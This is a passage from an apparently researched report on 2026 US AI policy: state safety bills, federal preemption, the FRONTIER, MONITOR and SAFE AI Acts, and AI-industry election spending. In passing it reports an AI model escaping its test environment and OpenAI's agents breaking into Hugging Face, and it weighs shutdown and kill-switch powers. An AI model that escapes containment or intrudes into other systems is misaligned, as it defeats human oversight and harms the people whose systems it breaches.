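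On 23 November Newsom asked legislators to pass the plan within 30 days, before he left office. By 1 December he was more cautious. He told an event in San Francisco that he expected the laws to pass within months and would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare (Wolffe 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). He preferred a special session, in which the laws could take effect sooner, but Wolffe thought Governor-elect Xavier Becerra was more likely to make that decision. Becerra had called the report "a starting point" and promised independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

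Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that when the new legislature met on 7 December, Bauer-Kahan and Senator Josh Becker introduced two bills that would write much of this into law. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would make developers assess severe threats before releasing a model or using it internally, though a model might still escape during the assessment. The state would assign evaluators to large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could suspend a model's training, use or release.

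Becker's SB 27 addresses the pace of AI development. Developers would publish each month how they divide their computing power among safety work, research and serving customers, and independent verifiers would check the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the computing power used for frontier research, delay the internal use of models that automate that research, and require developers to devote a minimum share of their computing power to reducing risks. A company might meet that minimum by relabeling ordinary engineering as safety work, so the verifiers would need to know how the computing power was actually used.

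## Congress, the White House and the attempt to override state laws

Opponents of state safety laws could fight them one at a time or ask the federal government to block them all. Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject entirely. Republican leaders, the White House and much of the AI industry have pursued preemption since 2025, so far without success. In December 2026, none of the three main federal AI bills would have overridden stronger state laws.

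### One national rule or none

A developer that sells the same model in every state could face fifty different sets of legal duties. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. Large companies can pay lawyers to keep track of them, but many start-ups can't. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, asked for uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

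Opponents of a federal override usually reply that Congress might ban state rules without passing a standard of its own, leaving developers subject only to the general law on negligence, fraud and so on. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September 2026, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups accepted a federal minimum but asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker national ones (ARI, 2026).

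The patchwork of state laws on frontier models is still small. A bill summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), names three state laws on frontier safety, in California, New York and Illinois, and New York rewrote its law to resemble California's. A developer could publish one safety framework for California and New York and meet the shorter of their reporting deadlines. State rules on hiring, chatbots and medical software differ much more, and most recent federal proposals would leave those rules in place. The patchwork argument for overriding state laws will get stronger if California adopts the shutdown powers and assigned evaluators its legislators proposed in December.

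### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The clause contained no federal safety standard, so the critics' objection fully applied to it.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the clause for the Senate. A budget bill can pass there with a simple majority, but only if its provisions mainly concern money. Cruz therefore made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal broadband funds, and later versions limited the condition to a new $500 million fund.

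The opposition included groups that rarely work together. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors, who thought states should make their own laws. Child safety groups wanted to keep rules on chatbots. Musicians wanted to keep a Tennessee law against AI imitations of their voices. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *The New York Times* that ten years was far too long for a technology changing this fast.

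Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and artists' rights. She withdrew her support about a day later, saying the exceptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

That margin exaggerates how unpopular preemption was. Cruz himself voted to remove the clause once the deal had collapsed, and other supporters had no reason to vote for keeping a clause that was bound to lose. The vote showed that preemption threatened enough popular laws to unite people who disagreed about the dangers of AI. It was not an endorsement of frontier safety laws, since California had not yet passed SB 53 and most of the coalition wanted to protect laws on children, artists and discrimination.

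Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 by proposing to add preemption to the annual defense bill. They dropped the idea in early December for lack of support.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so this one told federal agencies to put pressure on the states in other ways:

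- The Justice Department would set up a task force to sue states, including on the ground that their laws burden interstate commerce.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of state laws it considered onerous.
- States with such laws could lose part of their federal broadband money, and agencies would consider similar conditions for other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones.
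- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive practices.
- White House advisers would draft a preemption law for Congress, with exceptions for child safety and a few other subjects.

Each of these has a legal weakness. The Supreme Court's decision upholding California's pork law weakens the commerce argument. Congress, not the president, sets the conditions on federal grants. The communications commission's authority over AI models is much less clear than its authority over telephone and broadcast networks. Only the draft law could have settled the matter, but it needed the votes that the moratorium had failed to get.

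The order didn't stop states from regulating AI. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act about a week later, and SB 53 took effect in January. In *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that Governor Newsom signed 13 more AI bills on September 30, including one that prohibits employers from leaving firing decisions to AI alone. Republican-led Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. The best-known constitutional challenge to a state AI law, Colorado's AI Act, began with a suit by Elon Musk's xAI, not the Justice Department. The order may have discouraged legislators from introducing some bills, though nobody can count how many.

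### Investors in the White House

Some officials who worked on AI policy had come from venture capital. David Sacks, a co-founder of the firm Craft Ventures, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. Sriram Krishnan, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), left the firm to become a senior White House adviser on AI. In July 2025, while both were advisers, the administration's AI Action Plan said that federal AI funding should not go to states with burdensome AI rules. The December order later instructed agencies to act on this idea.

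The order also called for the Justice Department's task force and the Commerce Department to consult Sacks, and for him to help draft the preemption law. *The New York Times* had reported in November 2025 that he still held 449 investments in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest.

An investor who advises the president can influence him without lobbying, and the administration's policy in 2025 was close to what a16z wanted. This is only partial evidence that the investors caused the policy, because Cruz and other Republicans with no venture firm also favored preemption, as did OpenAI, which had asked the White House for protection from state laws in March 2025. The investors also had much more influence over an executive order, which only the president has to sign, than over Congress.

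By September 2026 Trump was promising to appoint a new "AI czar", and the investors still had a place in his administration. Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at a16z who joined the government in 2025, is now a vice chair of the task force asking AI companies to hire safety auditors. In 2024 his old firm objected to SB 1047's audits, arguing that auditors had no agreed standards.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

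In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which tried to combine preemption with a federal standard. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page draft with sections on frontier models, jobs, cybersecurity and research. The draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years but left states free to regulate uses of AI, roughly the division a16z had proposed in its roadmap.

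The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Industry, civil society and labor groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Three years is much shorter than ten, but it is still a long time for a state to wait, because at the pace METR measured in 2025, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow roughly 35-fold.

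Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the part on frontier models and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to Trahan's summary, it places developers in three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model and on critical safety incidents |
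| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and have an independent audit every year |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion | Let a licensed verification organization assess its safety measures continuously, with access to unredacted records |

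Under the bill, large developers could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, however long it lasts. Trahan's summary counts loss of control as a critical safety incident and does not mention an injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face might have required a report under the bill, though not under SB 53. A start-up that spends billions and earns almost nothing would have only the lightest duties, as it does under SB 53.

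The verification organizations would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk. This standard partly answers the complaint from a16z's Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy that laws make developers assess risks but not benefits. But a developer with high hopes for its model could use it to justify a great deal of risk.

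The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, after which the Secretary would need fresh findings. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, which leaves the burden of proof with the government, whereas Stuart Russell would have developers prove that their models are safe.

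The bill barred states from imposing new duties on developers covering outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. This was narrower than the June draft, and states could still protect minors and regulate particular uses. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the override, and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. States might also lose their powers before federal rules were ready, because the new under secretary would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

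### September 2026: blocked bills and a voluntary accord

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, members of both parties were preparing a safety bill that they hoped to introduce within days (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Republican senators then blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues. Fast-tracking a bill usually requires unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse, so the failed attempts are weak evidence of how many senators would have supported the bills in an ordinary vote.

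Trump sent conflicting signals in September. He called warnings about AI safety a "hoax". Then, in a post on 19 September, he blamed Democrats for the public's worries and promised that his administration would not "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth, but he also announced a government "AI Force". Ten days later he signed a safety accord at the White House with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now runs Musk's AI business.

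The companies promised internal controls, a team to oversee them, an independent outside auditor and an independent committee to review the findings. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mark Zuckerberg did, which was consistent with his opposition to a coordinated slowdown, because an audit need not delay the next model. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, raised the question of enforcement before the text was public. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

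### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, began work in mid-October. It told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The September accord had no deadlines, so the task force and the companies agreed on some in early December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company must form a safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

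This is quick compared with legislation. SB 1047's audits would have begun in 2026, more than a year after its passage, and the SAFE AI Act would delay most of its measures for 18 months. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Each company also hires its own auditor, which invites the "soft pressure" that METR's Rif Saurous described to California's senators.

The administration has used stronger powers against particular models. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* says the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Hashim and colleagues write that the administration effectively already requires approval before a frontier model is released. Trump's officials have therefore exercised a power that SB 1047 did not give California, while opposing the state laws that came after it. Developers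 have less protection under this approach than they would under the July FRONTIER Act, which required written findings, set time limits and allowed an appeal. That bill would also have stopped federal officials from using other laws to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

### Three bills without preemption

Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, before the full text was ready. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which became a discussion draft about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff of California announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The table relies mainly on Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three proposals.

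| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan, a Democrat | Schiff, a Democrat | Beyer and Jacobs, Democrats; Maloy, a Republican |
| Licensing | No approval before release, and no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Models must meet safety standards set by the government |
| Evaluation | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies, with tests before internal use or release |
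| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with emergency orders available almost at once |
| Liability | No comparable rule reported | No comparable rule reported | Developers liable for unintended actions of their models against third parties |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Status in early December 2026 | Revised version released | Announced 3 December | Discussion draft |

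MONITOR comes closest to Russell's comparison with medicines, since it would keep a model off the market until the government approved it. That protects the public if officials know how to judge a model. If they don't, they may approve dangerous models or delay harmless ones. A license also does nothing about a model that escapes during testing, before its developer has asked to release it.

SAFE addresses that problem more directly by putting government evaluators inside the company and requiring tests before internal use. These evaluators wouldn't depend on the developer for their next contract, as private auditors might. But the government would have to recruit people whom AI companies pay very well. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, prefers a competitive market of verifiers because it could adapt faster than fixed rules. That market would need protection against companies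 shopping for lenient verifiers, and the July FRONTIER Act ordered a yearly government report on the verifiers' independence.

SAFE's rule covers actions by a model that nobody intended, unlike the liability for misuse that start-ups feared in 2024. If OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face with no customer involved, Hugging Face has no one to sue for misuse.

SAFE is also the only one of the three that deals directly with pacing. The bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, require companies to limit how fast they increase a model's capabilities or the resources used to develop it. The center could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. They consider the bill's biggest problem to be that most of it would take effect only 18 months after passage,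 which would mean July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, emphasizes that her state could still set its own safeguards. Dropping preemption removed safety groups' main objection, but it may have reduced Republican support. The July FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The three later proposals have one Republican among them, although Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte.

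### How companies, investors and researchers responded

Many policy groups supported the July FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". That quotation comes from *What They're Saying*, a selection of praise compiled by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, so it doesn't represent opinion in general. The selection includes no AI developers or venture firms, though OpenAI later backed the bill's independent safety reviews.

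Anthropic circulated its own draft to lawmakers in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make a dangerous model harder to block than under current law. The federal law Amodei proposed six weeks later is much closer to SAFE than to his company's draft, though he proposed it without endorsing SAFE.

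a16z's published positions fit none of the three, because the firm wants Congress to override state rules on model development and require only disclosure. The July FRONTIER Act gave it part of the override, but with audits and emergency orders that go far beyond its roadmap. It would presumably object most to MONITOR, since a license is hardest on a small company that can't afford to wait for approval.

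The researchers' earlier statements also suggest where they would disagree. Congress cannot by itself create the international body that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio asked for in October. Andrew Ng's objection to regulating a technology instead of its uses applies to all three bills. Yann LeCun's concern about open models is most relevant to MONITOR and SAFE, the two bills that set conditions for releasing a model.

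### Scientists in the congressional record

Congress heard from both camps in 2023. In July, Bengio and Russell testified with Amodei before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, where Russell asked for a mandatory kill switch. LeCun defended open models before the Senate Intelligence Committee in September, and Ng gave his views to a Senate forum in December. Members had therefore heard the main arguments before California legislators saw SB 1047, but they passed no frontier safety law.

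The sponsors of the 2026 bills mostly cite incidents and warnings from inside the companies. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the model that had escaped its test environment that week when she supported the FRONTIER Act. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the Commerce Department's testing center track how far AI automates AI research. It responds to the employees' statement on pacing, which more than 1,300 people had signed by then, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that he had been hearing about an existential threat from AI for years, but he introduced MONITOR only after the incidents.

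Russell's proposal for a kill switch took a similar path. He had raised it in testimony, but Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to require one only three years later, after the AI escape and break-in at Hugging Face.

### The next Congress

None of the three main bills is law, and this Congress has little time left to pass them. It ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill that hasn't passed lapses and its sponsors must introduce it again. Democrats will then control Congress. In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a group to draft and endorse AI safety bills and to call in developers and experts quickly after serious incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*).

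A bill will still need Republican votes, because most legislation needs 60 Senate votes to end debate. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Some Republicans will probably ask for preemption in return for their votes, and safety groups may find it harder to refuse if the proposed federal rules are stricter than California's.

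## Election spending in 2026

While Congress argued over preemption, AI companies and investors tried to influence who would be elected to the next Congress. They mostly used super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates or coordinate with them. One network, Leading the Future, attacked the sponsor of New York's safety law and supported candidates who want a single national set of AI rules. Anthropic was a major funder of its rival, Public First, which outspent Leading the Future in the race they contested most heavily.

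### The crypto industry's method

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched the Leading the Future network in August 2025 and announced more than $100 million in funding. Other supporters included the AI search company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. According to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China win in AI, as well as "those who support that agenda". It would also try to counter the warnings of researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

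The founders of Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that a16z had also helped to finance. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against Katie Porter in a California Senate primary and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York, according to *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026). All three lost. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, is also a spokesman for Fairshake.

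Such a campaign can influence politicians who never appear in the ads. A legislator who sees a colleague lose may decide that a similar bill isn't worth the risk. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, described these strategies as partly "about sending a signal to other politicians" in Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

The threat of super PAC attacks weakens when many politicians ignore it. If a super PAC can afford to attack five candidates and ten lawmakers sponsor safety bills, each sponsor has a 50 percent chance of being a target. If 100 lawmakers sponsor them, the chance falls to 5 percent. The super PAC therefore has reason to attack early and to pick the best-known sponsor.

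Piper argues that the method worked for crypto because most voters ignored the subject. A lawmaker who opposed the crypto industry gained few votes and risked an expensive campaign against them. Voters care more about AI, so an attack on a candidate who wants to regulate it may draw attention to a popular position.

Leading the Future's ads often avoided the subject of AI. Its Republican affiliate, American Mission, spent about $372,000 promoting Texas congressional candidate Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) found no explicit mention of AI in the ad, and Gober won his primary. A separate affiliate, Think Big, supports Democrats, so the same donors can present themselves as allies to each party's voters.

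The network says it has raised more money than federal filings show. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put the network's 2025 receipts at $50.8 million, including $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The main committee raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, for a total of about $76 million. In April, the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The larger figure may include pledges, or money in groups that don't report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

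### Meta's committees and Public First

Meta set up its own committees, starting Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California in August 2025 and the American Technology Excellence Project, for races in other states, a month later. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) describes Meta-funded super PACs in Texas and California, and another that Google also supports, for California legislative races. Meta's focus on the states made sense because states had passed frontier safety laws and Congress had not.

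Public First began as a response to Leading the Future. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, runs it. The network includes three super PACs and a nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. One of the super PACs collects money from individuals, including $1 million from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The other two are Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans.

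Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and had given $40 million by November. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections. Axios reports in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) that the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy in the second quarter. That money could have come from other donors, since Carson told Newsday that his side had raised $30 million from other organizations before Anthropic's first gift. But the restriction has little practical effect, because if Anthropic pays for staff and lobbying, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

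OpenAI's connection to Leading the Future is also indirect, since Brockman, its president, gave as an individual. By September 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules, so his donations are an unreliable guide to the company's policy.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state Assembly, entered the race for an open Manhattan congressional seat in October 2025. The district is so Democratic that the June primary would almost certainly decide the winner.

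Think Big's first attack ad appeared in December and cost nearly $120,000. In a second, which cost $326,000, the group said that Bores had earned hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology for ICE, the federal immigration agency, while he worked at Palantir. The accusation was strange because the group's network had a Palantir co-founder among its donors, but it was more likely to worry Manhattan Democrats than an argument about compute thresholds. Bores says he left Palantir because of its immigration work, and City & State (2026) reported that he sent the group a cease-and-desist letter calling its statements false.

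Public First joined the New York congressional race in February with $450,000, after Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, later supported Bores through his own super PAC. This help drew criticism from one rival, Jack Schlossberg, who told Bores that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

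On 23 June Micah Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and on election night he told the two companies that he would not take his cues "from either of you". Former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support Lasher.

News reports give very different totals for what AI groups spent on Bores. One of the later accounts is *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

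| Source | Against Bores | For Bores | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsday | $7.6 million | More than $10 million | About $18 million | Spending before the vote, without Larsen's pledge of $3.5 million |
| Sledge | not given | not given | $21.3 million | The two main networks |
| Stan | More than $8.1 million | About $15 million | About $23 million | The two main networks |
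| Rogelberg | $8 million | $19 million | $27 million | Leading the Future and several pro-safety super PACs |
| WYSU | not given | not given | More than $29 million | All AI and technology groups |

The totals differ mostly because they were counted on different dates and include different groups. Adding the $3.3 million that Larsen's committee spent would raise Stan's total to about $26 million, close to Rogelberg's. Bores said after the vote that his opponents had spent more than $10 million. They had pledged that amount, but the filings show less.

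By any of these counts, AI groups spent more for Bores than against him, and about twice as much in the later figures. Leading the Future said it was standing up to an unprecedented effort by dark-money groups to promote him, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. But its own ads began about two months before that effort. Vlasto answers that the network had predicted from the beginning that Anthropic and its investors would spend millions on Bores.

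### Whether the attacks helped Bores

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that favors safety laws, said Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks. He argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that the backlash had brought Bores "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". WYSU also concludes that the ads, mailers and texts mainly raised Bores's profile.

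That seems plausible, because few voters follow their state legislature and the attacks made Bores nationally known as the candidate AI billionaires wanted to stop. But he had entered the race only two months before the first ad, and new candidates usually become better known as a campaign goes on. He also benefited from at least $15 million of favorable spending. Larsen said he got involved because of threats to make an example of candidates like Bores, so some of this money was a result of the attacks.

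Polls from early February would be the best evidence of whether the attacks on Bores helped him, because Leading the Future had already spent about $1 million by then and Public First had barely started. If his support had grown by that point, the attacks probably helped. If it grew only in the spring, spending by his own side and ordinary campaigning are more likely explanations.

His defeat did little for the industry's policy goals, since the winner supports the same law. Before the vote, Carson told Newsday, "We win either way." The effect on other politicians is harder to judge. Lasher co-sponsored the bill without becoming a target, so a cautious legislator might conclude that it is safe to vote for a safety bill but not to lead the effort. On the same day, though, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had defied White House pressure over his AI transparency bill, won his race for the Utah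 Senate.

### The November results

Democrats won at least seven Senate seats from Republicans on 3 November. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) cites an NBC projection of at least 258 House seats for Democrats, the party's largest total since 1993.

The table lists the general-election candidates in Gage (2026), *The AI factions*, a guide to AI politics from the Higher Ground Institute. It leaves out Leading the Future's winners in safe seats.

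| Network | Democrats it supported | Republicans it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | **Won:** Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | **Lost:** Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |
| Public First | **Won:** Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | **Won:** Pete Ricketts (Nebraska). **Lost:** Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |

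Leading the Future's largest loss was in South Carolina's Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million on Graham, according to Stan. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". The network also spent $590,428 on Flint, a House candidate.

Buckhout's defeat is less clearly a loss for the network. Leading the Future spent $509,000 in her primary, which she won, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). In the general election, Guardrails Alliance, a group of technology workers and activists who want stricter rules, spent $612,000 against her. White therefore lists the race under mixed results, while Gage counts it as one of three competitive general elections that Leading the Future lost.

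The two networks were on opposite sides in Florida's 25th district, where Leading the Future's candidate, Moskowitz, defeated Singer. Gage's summary that Leading the Future "lost every competitive race" can be true only if this race was not competitive.

Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won Nancy Pelosi's House seat in San Francisco. His victory shows that a politician can lead on AI safety and still win in the city where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. It is a weak test of whether Public First's spending affects elections, because he was already a well-known state senator and the seat was safe for Democrats.

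Public First's Republican losses matter more for legislation than its Democratic wins, because a safety bill will need Republican votes in the Senate. In July its nonprofit had started a $15 million project to build support among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Apart from Ricketts, it can point to few new Republican members of Congress.

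### What the trackers count

The best-known spending totals for the election range from about $50 million to $250 million.

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |
| $72.3 million | Transformer's tracker, as of 6 November, in Gage | AI-focused super PACs in federal races |
| $79 million | Molly White's Tech Influence Watch, in Stan | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races |
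| $250 million | White | AI and crypto super PACs together |

Crypto groups spent about $170 million of the last figure. They also had the most expensive defeat of the night. Fairshake and its allies spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won.

Both AI trackers use spending that super PACs report to the FEC, but they classify some groups differently. White includes Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group that spent about $2 million on losing Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas. Such differences may explain much of the $7 million gap.

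Spending totals can differ even for a single race. Transformer's tracker listed $3.2 million for South Carolina, while White put the total at nearly $4.1 million and press reports put it at $4.8 million. Some of these figures may predate the last filings or include advertising not yet reported in them.

By Transformer's count, groups that favor stronger rules spent $44.4 million on federal races, compared with $27.9 million from the industry side. But Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the election, and the totals leave out Meta's state committees, other state races and lobbying. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reported in August that both camps were also spending on state elections.

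### Money and the national swing

Both networks have described the results in their own favor. Public First called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although most of the Republicans it backed lost. Leading the Future said it was committed to several elections and that "2028 will show who actually cares". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

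Party explains the results better than either network's money does. Of the 13 candidacies in the table of November results, all five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Predicting the results by party alone would have been right for 12 of the 13, compared with eight for predicting that every Public First candidate would win and every Leading the Future candidate would lose.

Voters also had larger concerns than AI regulation. *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) attributes the Republican defeat to President Trump's agenda, the Iran war and rising costs. Big spenders with other causes also did badly. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) notes that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that two billionaires lost their own races.

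According to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Democrats in more than 130 races ran ads against data centers or technology companies. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of respondents said that AI and data centers had strongly influenced how they voted. That result combines two issues, since someone who votes against a data center because of its water use or its effect on electricity bills may have no opinion about safety tests for frontier models. In June, before the summer's hacking incidents, AI ranked 29th among 39 issues in a survey that Rogelberg cites.

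The choice of races can make almost any record look good or bad. Fairshake advertised that it had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, grouped the races by expected closeness. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future could similarly raise its success rate from 25 to 88 percent by adding 20 safe winners to one victory and three defeats.

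Groups opposed to the industry can also overstate their record. Guardrails Alliance and another group, Tomorrow Together, opposed ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. Their lists add up to 11 because both include Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. The national swing helps to explain the defeats of the nine Republicans, but not that of Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

A fairer test would compare each candidate's result with what the swing predicted for the district. If Republicans in similar seats lost eight points compared with 2024, and a Republican with AI money lost six, the money might have added two points. Three races are far too few for this test. If results in individual districts typically differ from the prediction by five points, the average for three candidates has a standard error of 5/√3, or 2.9 points, so the money would need to move the vote by nearly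 six points to be detectable. With 75 candidates, an effect of a little over one point would be detectable. Researchers would still have to account for the fact that super PACs don't choose their candidates at random.

The general election was also a poor test because the networks mostly stayed out of it. A few days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their spending had gone to contested general-election races.

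In a primary, a swing between parties can't explain the result, because the candidates all belong to the same party. The most likely case of AI money changing a result was the March Democratic primary in North Carolina's 4th district. Public First spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who led by only about 1,000 votes, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Results elsewhere were mixed. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and crypto groups "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries two weeks later.

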